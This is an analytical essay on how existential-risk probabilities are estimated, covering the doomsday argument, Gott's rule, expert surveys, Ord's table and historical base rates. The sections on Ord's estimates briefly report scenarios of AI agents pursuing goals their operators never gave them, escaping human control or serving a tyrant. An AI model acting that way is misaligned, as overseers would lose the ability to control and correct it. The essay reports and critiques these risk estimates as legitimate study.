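Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already modeled this objection. They assumed that early humans had to pass another step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If that step comes by chance at a constant rate, the limits barely change, however slow the rate. The limit of 1 in 14,000 rises to 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to about 1 in 53,000. This is because where extinction is frequent, the few species that reach science must have done so unusually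 fast. If species typically died out within a thousand years, those that reached science would have only about a thousand years of history behind them, far less than humanity's 200,000.

The limits fail only if science almost never arrives early. If it always took 200,000 years, every species that developed science would look back on at least that much history, however high its risk of extinction had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (the paper gives one in 200 million). Anyone who supposes that humanity was that lucky can hardly rule out that some humans would have developed science early. There is also evidence that development could have gone faster, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years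 before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction was needed. The 5.5 in the volcano example compares the true chance of an eruption with the frequency survivors should expect to see. If the true chance is 1 in 2, they should expect eruptions in 1 period out of 11. It doesn't follow that survivors who see 1 in 11 should infer 1 in 2, because a world that dangerous seldom has any survivors. Suppose the record covers eleven periods with one eruption, which people survived. The probability of that record is about 0.04 if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, and about 0.0005 if it is 1 in 2. The record favours the lower figure by roughly 70 to 1, and Q cancels out.

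Thomas makes the same point by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. Unlike humans, the Martian could have discovered that humans were extinct. But both know the same facts about the Earth's past, so Thomas sees no reason for them to estimate its dangers differently. Likewise, the fact that humans lasted long enough to become scientists is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treated this fact as given when they tested for bias. Counting it as evidence restores their original limits exactly, even if science always takes 200,000 years to develop.

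The arithmetic is sound, but the argument relies on the principle that people should match their beliefs to the known chances, without adjusting for how many people would exist under each outcome. Thomas acknowledges that this principle is controversial, and the doomsday argument does make that adjustment.

### Leslie's urns

The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it, and Leslie set it out in print in 1989. Bostrom, in the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, explains the reasoning with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, numbered from 1 upwards. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws ball number 7 from it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this is the small urn is

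(½ × 1/10) ÷ (½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1/1,000,000) = 99.999 per cent

In the argument, the balls are people and the number on each is its birth rank, meaning its place in the order of all human births. Suppose that the total number of humans who ever live will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and that the evidence about hazards gives the smaller total a probability of only 5 per cent. Bostrom puts our birth rank at about 60 billion. If we may treat ourselves as a random draw from all humans, that rank had a chance of 1 in 200 billion under the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion under the second. The probability of the smaller total becomes

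(0.05 × 1,000) ÷ (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) = 98 per cent

Even so, the smaller total leaves room for another 140 billion births, which would take a thousand years at today's rate. Leslie also stressed that the argument only shifts probabilities. People who start out confident enough of a long future can remain fairly confident, and they can improve the odds by reducing the hazards.

### Gott's rule and the choice of measure

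The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion without estimating the hazards. *A grim reckoning* (Gott 1997) describes his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He had come at no special moment, so there was a 50 per cent chance that his visit came during the middle half of the Wall's existence. In that case, the Wall would last for between a third and three times its current age, or between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell twenty years later, within that range.

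For 95 per cent confidence the limits are 1/39 and 39 times the past. With 200,000 years behind it, our species should last at least another 5,100 years and at most 7.8 million. In the original paper in *Nature*, Gott (1993) gives the general formula: the probability that the future exceeds Y times the past is 1/(1 + Y). The chance that humanity ends within the next century is therefore

100 ÷ (200,000 + 100) = 0.05 per cent

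Someone who starts by treating every yearly risk as equally plausible gets the same figure from the survival record, because the two formulas are mathematically identical.

But the number of people has not stayed constant. A person picked at random from all of history is much more likely to come from a crowded century than from the Stone Age, so Bostrom measures the past in births. Kaneda and Haub (2021), in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, estimate 117 billion births so far and another 4 billion by 2050, or about 140 million a year. A century at that rate adds 14 billion, and Gott's rule gives

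14 ÷ (117 + 14) = 10.7 per cent

The risk is now two hundred times as high. Converted to years at today's birth rate, the 95 per cent interval runs from 21 years to about 33,000.

A third option is to count years of life. *Doomsday Argument with Strong Self-Sampling Assumption*, an online post, points out that this requires only population sizes, whereas counting births also requires guesses about ancient birth rates. If the people born so far lived 25 years on average, a population that stayed at today's 8.2 billion would add more than a quarter to the total within a century, and the risk would be about 22 per cent.

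The inputs are also rough. Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the figure of 117 billion. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC range from 1 to 20 million. With Bostrom's older figure of 60 billion births, the risk for the next century would be 19 per cent.

Gott bases his interval of 5,100 to 7.8 million years on humanity's age in years, but two of his other arguments count people, which is a reason to prefer births as the measure. He argues that we should expect to live in a century with a high population, because that is when most people are born. He also puts the chance that humanity will colonise the galaxy at one in a billion, because colonisation would place us among the first billionth of all humans.

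Bostrom rejects Gott's rule because it ignores everything else we know. For example, a terrorist who has parked a truck full of explosives near Stonehenge should not predict the monument's future from its age. Gott tested the rule on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993, and reports in *Space Longevity* that 94.55 per cent of their remaining times in office fell within the 95 per cent limits, with one case undecided. That is excellent calibration, but a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing one case from another, as Brier's was by saying "30 per cent" every day. The rule works on average for many leaders observed at arbitrary points in their careers, but it may be badly wrong about a leader who faces an election next week or a species that has just invented new weapons.

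### Which people count

Anyone who treats themselves as a random draw from a class must specify the class. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, considers this choice the argument's biggest problem. Including or excluding earlier human species, or descendants with computers in their brains, can easily change the resulting probabilities by a factor of ten. If such descendants are excluded, the class could end while civilisation flourished, which would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

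The physicist Fergus Simpson replies in *Apocalypse Now?* that having many classes is harmless. Anyone can rank people by latitude of birth instead of date of birth. In each group a person belongs to, the number born further south gives a reasonable estimate of the number born further north. Different groups have different totals, and nobody considers the estimates contradictory. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion for nested classes. A person has a higher birth rank in the genus *Homo* than in *Homo sapiens*, and should expect correspondingly more future members of the genus.

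These replies remove the contradiction, but a forecaster still has to choose the class whose end would be a catastrophe. For existential risk, the right class includes every possible descendant, but its future members are also the ones who least resemble the people in the sample.

Neal also applies the argument in reverse. The last human alive, knowing that nobody would come after, would have to conclude that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues accept this, but argue that unusual data mislead people in ordinary statistics too, and that a real last survivor would have plenty of other evidence about the past.

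### Whether existing is evidence

The best-known way to cancel the doomsday argument is the self-indication assumption, under which a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses the example of a coin toss that decides whether 10 or 1,000 people will exist. By doomsday reasoning, someone who learns that they are among the first ten should favour the small group by 100 to 1. But if a person is 100 times as likely to exist in the large group, they should have favoured that group by 100 to 1 before learning their rank. The two factors cancel, leaving even odds. Under the same assumption, humanity's birth rank doesn't change an estimate of extinction risk based on evidence about hazards.

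The drawback of the self-indication assumption is that it favours universes with more observers, whatever the subject. A philosopher who accepted it could be almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the cosmological theory implying more observers was the true one. Brewer and colleagues find the same fault in Neal's method, which treats as evidence only that someone with exactly our memories exists somewhere. In their example, a person who knows nothing about astronomy becomes 99.9 per cent sure, merely from existing, that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Ćirković, in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, examined several arguments for the self-indication assumption and found them flawed or inconclusive.

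Brewer and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps the doomsday shift. They consider the probability that a particular person exists and is also the one "selected" from everyone who ever lives. If her description includes her birth rank, only one place in history could be hers, however many people come later. A larger total therefore doesn't make her more likely to exist, but it does lower her chance of being selected, which is 1/N if N people ever live.

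In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz gives an example that makes the shift hard to accept. In it, humans have built a device that will destroy everyone if a certain digit of a physical constant is even, and guarantee survival for millions of years if it is odd. The odds are equal before birth rank is considered. Doomsday reasoning then makes it almost certain that the digit is even, although nobody has measured it. Under Thomas's principle, people keep the known chance, which avoids this result. Bostrom also thinks the doomsday argument fails, although he considers most of the published refutations mistaken.

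### How much pessimism the argument can support

Even if one accepts the 1/N factor, the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Schwarz objects to examples with only two possible totals. If every total up to 10^100 is equally plausible beforehand, the great majority of the probability is still on enormous totals after the shift, and the chance that humanity ends within the next 14 billion births is about 0.06 per cent. Under Gott's rule, each power of ten is equally plausible beforehand, and the chance is 10.7 per cent.

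Leslie's version can produce much higher figures. Suppose the evidence about hazards puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 per cent, and that survival would certainly lead to a total of 200 trillion people. The argument then raises the chance of extinction to 94 per cent. If survival would lead to a total of only a trillion, the chance rises to 7 per cent. If the 99 per cent chance of survival is divided equally between totals of 1, 10 and 200 trillion, the chance of extinction rises to 17 per cent. Most of the remaining probability then goes to the total of a trillion, which leaves room for another 6,000 years of births at the present rate. The argument makes extinction this century nearly certain only for people who expect either an early end or a vast future and think anything in between is unlikely.

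Applied to the number of births, Gott's rule gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will be extinct by the time another 117 billion people have been born, which would take about 840 years. It gives a 37 per cent risk of extinction within five centuries, slightly above the 30 per cent implied by Leslie's own estimate. Both figures imply a better than even chance of surviving the next century.

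## Whole-century estimates by scholars, from Rees to Ord

Leslie started from the doomsday argument, which reasons from birth rank, and adjusted for the hazards he knew of. He concluded that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 percent", as Aird quotes him. This implies a risk of at least 30 per cent. Aird correctly converts 30 per cent over five centuries to just under 7 per cent a century. The encyclopaedia article *Global catastrophic risk* gives about 9 per cent, but that rate would compound to nearly 38 per cent over five centuries.

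Bostrom's first well-known figure has no time limit. In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, he considered the chance that an existential disaster "will do us in" and wrote that "setting this probability lower than 25% would be misguided". He added that the best estimate might be considerably higher. A total risk of 25 per cent could mean 2.8 per cent a century, if the danger is constant and lasts a thousand years, or 25 per cent this century, if all the danger falls within it.

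In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees put the odds that present civilisation would last until 2100 at "no better than fifty-fifty". He was estimating the fall of a civilisation, Leslie the death of everyone, and Bostrom any existential disaster. One person could therefore consistently accept all three figures if they thought that civilisation may well fall this century but that people would usually recover.

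### The 2008 Oxford survey

In July 2008 researchers met in Oxford for what Bostrom, opening the event, thought might be the first conference to cover the full range of global catastrophic risks, according to Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report the participants' best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are the medians:

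| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
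| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | – | – | 19% |

Participants evidently thought that AI would kill in a different way from older dangers. They gave a 5 per cent chance both to AI killing a billion people and to AI causing extinction, as if any AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone. They rated extinction a tenth as likely as a billion deaths for nuclear war, and a hundredth as likely for a natural pandemic.

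The listed hazards do not quite account for the total of 19 per cent. "All wars" already includes nuclear wars, so the nuclear row can be left out. The other seven, treated as independent, give a 15.6 per cent chance of extinction. Reaching 19 would take another 4 per cent from hazards not on the list, and participants named several, including a totalitarian world government and disasters caused by climate change. But the gap may result from using medians, because the median total need not match the total implied by the median for each hazard. Suppose one person puts 10 per cent on AI and nothing on pandemics, a second does the reverse, and a third puts nothing on either. The median for each hazard is zero, while the median total is 10 per cent.

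Sandberg and Bostrom do not say how many people answered. The appendix to a later review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* by Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), gives the number as 13, as Aird notes in *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020). With so few answers, one or two different respondents could have changed the medians noticeably.

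Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take their survey's results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If ten people give figures and three leave blanks, the median lies between the fifth and sixth highest figures, but counting the blanks as zeros lowers it to the seventh highest. They also warned of unpacking bias (people give a higher total when someone lists the ways a thing could happen) and of the tendency to overrate dangers that come easily to mind. Aird adds that people who study existential risk may have chosen the subject because they were already pessimistic, and he quotes two later researchers who objected that nobody had tested the participants' calibration beforehand.

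The survey spread anyway. Aird guessed in 2020 that most readers of his post had seen its figures, and he thought the figures had influenced his own choice of career.

### How 9.5 per cent became an estimate

Another figure that circulated widely was a 9.5 per cent risk of extinction within a century, which nobody had estimated. It came from the *Stern Review* (2006), a British government report on the economics of climate change by the economist Nicholas Stern. Stern had to decide how much weight to give to benefits that people will enjoy far in the future. He saw no ethical reason to value people less for being born later, but he allowed for the possibility that they would never be born. So he assumed that humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year. A benefit t years away then gets a weight of

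0.999^t

which is 0.905 after a hundred years. The missing 9.5 per cent is the assumed chance that nobody will be there to benefit. Stern needed a rate to complete an economic calculation, and he had no evidence that extinction really was that likely. Taken literally, the same rate would give humanity a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of lasting another 10,000 years.

Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, wrote that the *Stern Review* had "suggested" a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), by the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, describes how a full-page quotation in the same report turned the suggestion into an "estimate" and added that, if it was correct, the typical person was over five times likelier to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. The Atlantic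 built an article, *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), around the comparison, and the original text attributed the 9.5 per cent to the Global Challenges Foundation as its own estimate. In Fortune, Geier's *Don't Worry About Car Crashes* (2016) presented the yearly 0.1 per cent as something the *Stern Review* believed.

A critic on the blogging site Tumblr pointed out the mistake. The report's authors conceded it within days, as Cook (2016) recounts in *The end is nigh!*, and The Atlantic corrected its article. (Its note on the correction gave the yearly chance as .01, which is ten times too high.)

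The number stayed in use after the correction. In *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum offered a range of 5 to 19 per cent and listed four sources: the Oxford survey, the *Stern Review*, a magazine article that cited the survey, and the 2016 report, which cited both the survey and the review. The four sources therefore rested largely on one small survey and on Stern's rate, which the contributor knew was an assumption. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that probabilities produced for purposes such as discounting are easy to misapply. Aird left Stern's figure out of his database for this reason.

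### Ord's table

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) was a much more thorough attempt. It discusses the hazards one at a time and ends with a table of Ord's personal estimates of the chance that each causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, that is, by about 2120:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
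| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI is what other writers call misaligned AI. The "other" risks include nanotechnology, lasting dystopias, microbes brought back from other planets, and extreme scientific experiments.

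If the causes are independent, humanity gets through the century only by avoiding each of them, and the total risk is

1 − (9/10 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × …) = 17.8 per cent

Adding the entries gives 19.0 per cent, which is too high because it counts a future with two catastrophes twice. Treating the risks as independent gives 17.8 per cent, while Ord's own total is one in six, or 16.7 per cent. His total could be lower because the risks are correlated, since people careless enough to let one catastrophe happen would probably be exposed to others. But the entries are so heavily rounded that rounding alone could explain a difference of one percentage point.

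The first four rows make up 98 per cent of the sum, and AI alone makes up more than half. Without AI, the total would be 8.7 per cent. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together add only 0.3 percentage points. The "unforeseen" and "other" rows, which give readers the least to examine, make up more than a quarter of the sum.

### How Ord reached the figures

For AI, Ord began with what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a 1 in 2 chance that somebody will build AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task within the century. To get to 1 in 10, such agents must have a 1 in 5 chance of causing an existential catastrophe:

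1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

Surveys support the first factor, at least as a report of what researchers think. The second is Ord's own judgement, based on how hard it looks to give such agents the right goals and how little control humans might keep over agents that outperformed them.

Ord reached his estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics by judgement rather than from a formula, drawing on the record of laboratory escapes, the history of state weapons programmes, and the spread of biotechnology to more people. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, he explains that this spread worries him because, although very few people would want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, the chance that one of them is able to do so grows as more people gain the ability.

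Ord could base his estimates for natural hazards on humanity's long record of survival and the frequency of past disasters, but even these inputs need care. The Precipice's *Errata* corrects the rate of eruptions as large as Toba's some 74,000 years ago from one in 80,000 years to one in 800,000. At the corrected rate, the chance of such an eruption in any century is 1 in 8,000. If eruptions of that size were the only volcanic danger, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for volcanic risk would imply that four out of five of them permanently ruin humanity's prospects. That looks high, since humanity survived Toba, but the estimate is too small to affect his total.

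Ord's estimates also allow for people responding to the dangers. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he said he would put the total risk at about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring these dangers. He expects people to take them more seriously, so his estimate is half that, one in six. Two people who agree entirely about the technology could therefore give totals that differ by a factor of two because one has more faith in governments.

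Ord doesn't think the risk will stay this high. At one in six per century, humanity's chance of survival would fall below half in less than four centuries, but he gives it about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. Since he puts the chance of getting through this century at five in six, his estimate implies about a 60 per cent chance of success in all the time that follows.

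In the 2024 talk, Ord revisited four of the entries but gave no new numbers. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered and because new research had lowered the estimated chance of extreme warming from a given amount of carbon. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine and the likely end of limits on American and Russian arsenals. The risks from engineered pandemics and AI had changed in too many ways for him to say whether they had risen or fallen. For example, developers had produced Covid vaccines in only a year, but governments had then spent little on preparing for the next pandemic.

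On AI, he saw better government oversight but also a race between the world's largest companies. He also thought it important that the new language models, unlike the game-playing systems that led the field when he wrote the book, were not inherently agents pursuing goals. He expected people to turn them into agents, and companies have since done so, which removes much of this reassurance.

Ord explained that he had rounded the original figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed enough to alter them. A risk could double without its figure in the table changing, so the table is a poor way to track whether the world is becoming safer.

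### Definitions and precision

Ord told readers not to treat his numbers as precise or completely objective. He meant the numbers to show the right order of magnitude, and wrote that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), found even this claim surprisingly confident. Aird thought that even after a decade of study, it might still be appropriate to be uncertain about the number of zeros for some hazards.

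A commenter on Aird's post showed that the two caveats are equivalent. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two neighbouring powers of ten is √10, or about 3.16, times the lower one. An estimate rounded to the correct power of ten can therefore be wrong by a factor of at most about 3.

The combined risk is 6 per cent if every entry is three times too high, and 47 per cent if every entry is three times too low. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the same person made all the estimates, and someone who is too gloomy about AI may also be too gloomy about pandemics.

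Aird also asked what the AI entry covers. An AI could pursue goals its operators never gave it, which is the scenario Ord discusses most. It could also make a catastrophic mistake while trying to obey, or faithfully obey a tyrant. It could give people what they think they value instead of what they really value, or unintentionally upset the balance between nuclear powers. Ord mentions deliberate misuse and a slow slide into a future controlled by AI, but Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 includes them. Ord can hardly have omitted them for being too small, since his table includes a risk of one in a billion. If they are missing, his total for AI should be higher than 1 in 10.

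Some comparisons between rows are odd too. Ord rates environmental damage other than climate change, such as species loss or resource depletion, as ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics. Aird thought it less dangerous than nuclear war or climate change, though he admitted he had no real argument for this. He was also surprised that Ord rated unforeseen risks 33 times as high as nuclear war. A high figure for unforeseen risks is defensible, because somebody making such a table in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons, but that example doesn't show whether the figure should be 1 in 30 or 1 in 300.

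### Missing evidence

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more basic objection in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of essays on his blog, arguing that Ord's evidence doesn't support numbers this high. Evidence that laboratories leak and that states have built biological weapons doesn't show that a pandemic has a 1 in 30 chance of permanently ending humanity's prospects. The same gap exists for nuclear war. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord says that with present arsenals there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to human extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for nuclear war therefore largely reflects what scientists might have missed.

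James Fodor, another critic, made his own estimates, which Aird's database records. He put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002 per cent, or 1 in 500,000, nearly 17,000 times lower than Ord's, although he counted only extinction. Fodor gave these numbers to show how far he disagreed and did not want anyone to take them very seriously. Other researchers disputed his inputs, and one offered much higher figures for AI.

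Replacing two of the numbers in Ord's table with Fodor's still gives a total of 5.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the "unforeseen" and "other" rows. A critic who refutes most of the case about AI and pandemics is therefore left with a risk of about 1 in 18, mostly from hazards that Ord treats only briefly or cannot name. To reach a much lower total, the critic would also have to argue that those rows are too high, which is hard for dangers nobody has identified.

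The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives a statistical reason to distrust the highest estimates. When someone ranks many risks using estimates with large random errors, the ones at the top tend to be those with the largest upward errors, an effect statisticians call the optimizer's curse. If ten hazards each have a true risk of one in a million and the estimates have a standard error of two orders of magnitude, the highest estimate will typically be about a thousand times too high.

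titotal's own model gives a median factor of more than 50,000, though the author disclaims expertise and says the article is not rigorous. The result depends on the size of the errors. If the standard error is only a factor of 3, the highest of ten equal risks will typically look about five times too high. A careful estimator can also correct for the problem by pulling extreme estimates towards a typical value. So the curse would badly damage Ord's table if his estimates are as uncertain as Aird suspects, and do much less harm if they are as good as Ord believes.

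### No frequency behind the number

*Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* objects on statistical grounds that most of these figures are not based on a set of repeated events. Asteroids are the exception, and for them Ord's estimate of 1 in a million is 300 times the calculated chance of an extinction-level impact. Definitions may explain part of the difference, since Ord also counts impacts that leave survivors who never recover. But a 300-fold gap on the best-measured hazard is hard to reconcile with an error of a factor of 3.

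Requiring estimates of AI risk to rest on observed frequencies would not help much. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe existing systems rather than the future ones that people fear. Baum's reply to Beard and colleagues, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute presents in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, makes the general point that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot be used to measure their risk. An estimate made without a frequency is therefore a judgement, but that is no reason to replace it with a lower one.

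Ord's other defence is that the case for acting does not depend on the total risk being one in six. He argues that a 1 in 100 risk of losing humanity's whole future would call for much the same response. This is a good answer to someone who thinks his total is ten or twenty times too high, because few people would accept a 1 per cent chance of such a loss if they could cheaply reduce it. It is less persuasive against Fodor, who puts the pandemic risk at 1 in 500,000, a level at which a government might reasonably spend its next million on something else. The exact figure also matters for Ord's claim that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period, and for deciding which hazard to fund first.

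The number's size is also useful for persuasion. The data scientist who raised the complaint about frequency suspects that "1 in 100" might feel small enough to ignore and "1 in 3" might cause panic or sound absurd, while one in six has about the right psychological effect. That would explain why it became famous, but it isn't evidence that Ord chose it for effect, and he published the rows it comes from.

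### What kind of evidence the numbers are

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of existential hazards and rated the methods behind them. Almost half of the sources relied at least partly on somebody's subjective opinion, including every source on AI. Their ratings for the kinds of method used in the best-known estimates are:

| Method | Example | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Usefulness for policy |
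|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument from humanity's place in history | Gott | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| One person's opinion | Rees, Bostrom, Stern | Low to medium | Very low | Low |
| Average of many opinions | 2008 survey | Medium | Low | Low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Asteroid impacts | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured group judgement | – | Medium to high | Medium | Medium |

Beard and colleagues count Rees's and Stern's figures as opinions given without clear reasoning. Stern's figure barely qualifies as an estimate, since he was choosing a discount rate. Beard and colleagues think Bostrom adjusted a starting probability that came from more abstract arguments.

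Their review appeared shortly before Ord's *The Precipice* and does not rate his estimates. Ord's table is still one person's opinion, but he followed one of the practices they recommend by splitting the total risk into separate threats and giving a probability for each. A reader who disagrees with one probability can change it and recalculate the total, which isn't possible with Rees's fifty-fifty estimate. Readers can't do the same within Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, because he doesn't calculate it by multiplying smaller probabilities that they could inspect.

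A more elaborate calculation would not necessarily be more reliable. Beard and colleagues describe two groups that used the same simple model for the risk of a pandemic starting in a laboratory and reached answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues recommend structured group methods such as the Delphi technique. A panel answers the questions, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them, panelists with extreme answers have to defend them, and then everyone may revise. When their review appeared, nobody had used the technique to quantify existential risk. They also point out that a few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, yet few people who publish existential-risk estimates report having had any.

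In May 2020, Aird's database contained eight estimates of total risk that could be converted to a single century. Their mean was 18.2 per cent and their median 17.6, very close to Ord's one in six. This agreement does not confirm Ord's figure, because his is one of the eight, the estimators had often read one another's work, and they were estimating different outcomes, ranging from extinction to the end of present civilisation. The estimates range from about 1 to 51 per cent. The philosopher William MacAskill, Ord's colleague at Oxford, gave one of the lowest, putting existential risk for the rest of the century at 1 per cent, though he knew much the same evidence and arguments as Ord.

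## Nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

Most of Ord's total comes from technologies that have not yet killed people in large numbers, but wars, epidemics and famines have done so often enough that their frequency can be estimated. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population at the time. He found that 11 events since 1500 have killed at least 1 per cent of humanity within a decade: six famines, three epidemics and the two world wars. That is a rate of about 2 per cent a year for such events.

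None of the 11 events began after 1945. If the chance of one starting were 2 per cent a year, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance of seeing none in 81 years, so their absence is only weak evidence that the rate has fallen. Steinhardt hopes that better food production and storage have made famines permanently rarer. He attributes the decline in major wars to American dominance, which he thinks may be ending.

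For events that kill 10 per cent of humanity, Steinhardt gives a rate of 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent a century. He got this rate from a curve on which the frequency of events that killed at least 1 per cent is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed, so events ten times as deadly should be a tenth as frequent. Only two events on his list killed more than 10 per cent: the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (15 per cent) and the Black Death in the fourteenth (27 per cent). Two in about 2,000 years is 0.1 per cent a year, or just under 10 per cent a century. This is half the rate from the curve, which is fairly good agreement given that medieval death tolls are partly guesswork.

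### How far the record reaches

If the same curve continued to r = 100 per cent, the rate of extinction would be 0.02 per cent a year, or about 2 per cent a century. But at this rate, a species would have only an e^(−40) chance of surviving for 200,000 years, about four in a billion billion. The curve must therefore drop somewhere above the Black Death's 27 per cent. In geology too, such curves, which statisticians call power laws, typically hold over only part of the range, partly because the size of the system limits the largest events, according to *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018).

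Estimates of extinction risk from war alone depend heavily on which years of data they use. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, fits power laws to yearly conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000, using smaller and smaller sets of the deadliest years. The worst year in that period killed about 1 per cent of humanity. A curve fitted to nearly half of the years implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 8,000, close to an earlier estimate by the researcher Stephen Clare. With only the 32 deadliest years, the risk is about 1 in 110 billion.

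The author prefers the smaller figure because the deadliest years are the most relevant to extinction. But there are few such years, and the older death tolls include a large correction for missing records. Peter Brecke, who compiled the death tolls and suggested the correction, called it "not much better than a wild-assed guess". The correction moves the deadliest years from the world wars to the Thirty Years' War. The data also include no nuclear exchange. A long record of wars fought with other weapons is good evidence that such wars don't threaten the species, but not evidence of what thousands of nuclear warheads would do.

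Historical rates are therefore a reasonable guide to how often disasters kill a tenth or perhaps a quarter of humanity. Estimating the risk of extinction requires working out how a particular hazard would reach everyone else.

### The chance of nuclear war

A nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe by famine only if it grew into a large exchange, the burning cities put enough soot into the upper atmosphere to ruin harvests around the world, and the famine left either no survivors or survivors who never rebuilt. The probability is

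P(war) × P(large exchange, given war) × P(global famine, given a large exchange) × P(no survivors or no recovery, given famine)

The largest expert survey on the first of these is by Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The table adds the risk per century if the yearly risk stays constant:

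| Group | Median, by 2045 | Equivalent per century |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 5% |
| Nuclear experts | 5% | 23% |
| US public | 10% | 41% |

The experts and superforecasters took the task seriously, typically spending nine hours on two questionnaires. But most of them lived in the United States or Western Europe, and very few in East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the wars in question would start.

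Individual forecasters can differ far more than these medians suggest. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their answers ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000, a factor of four million.

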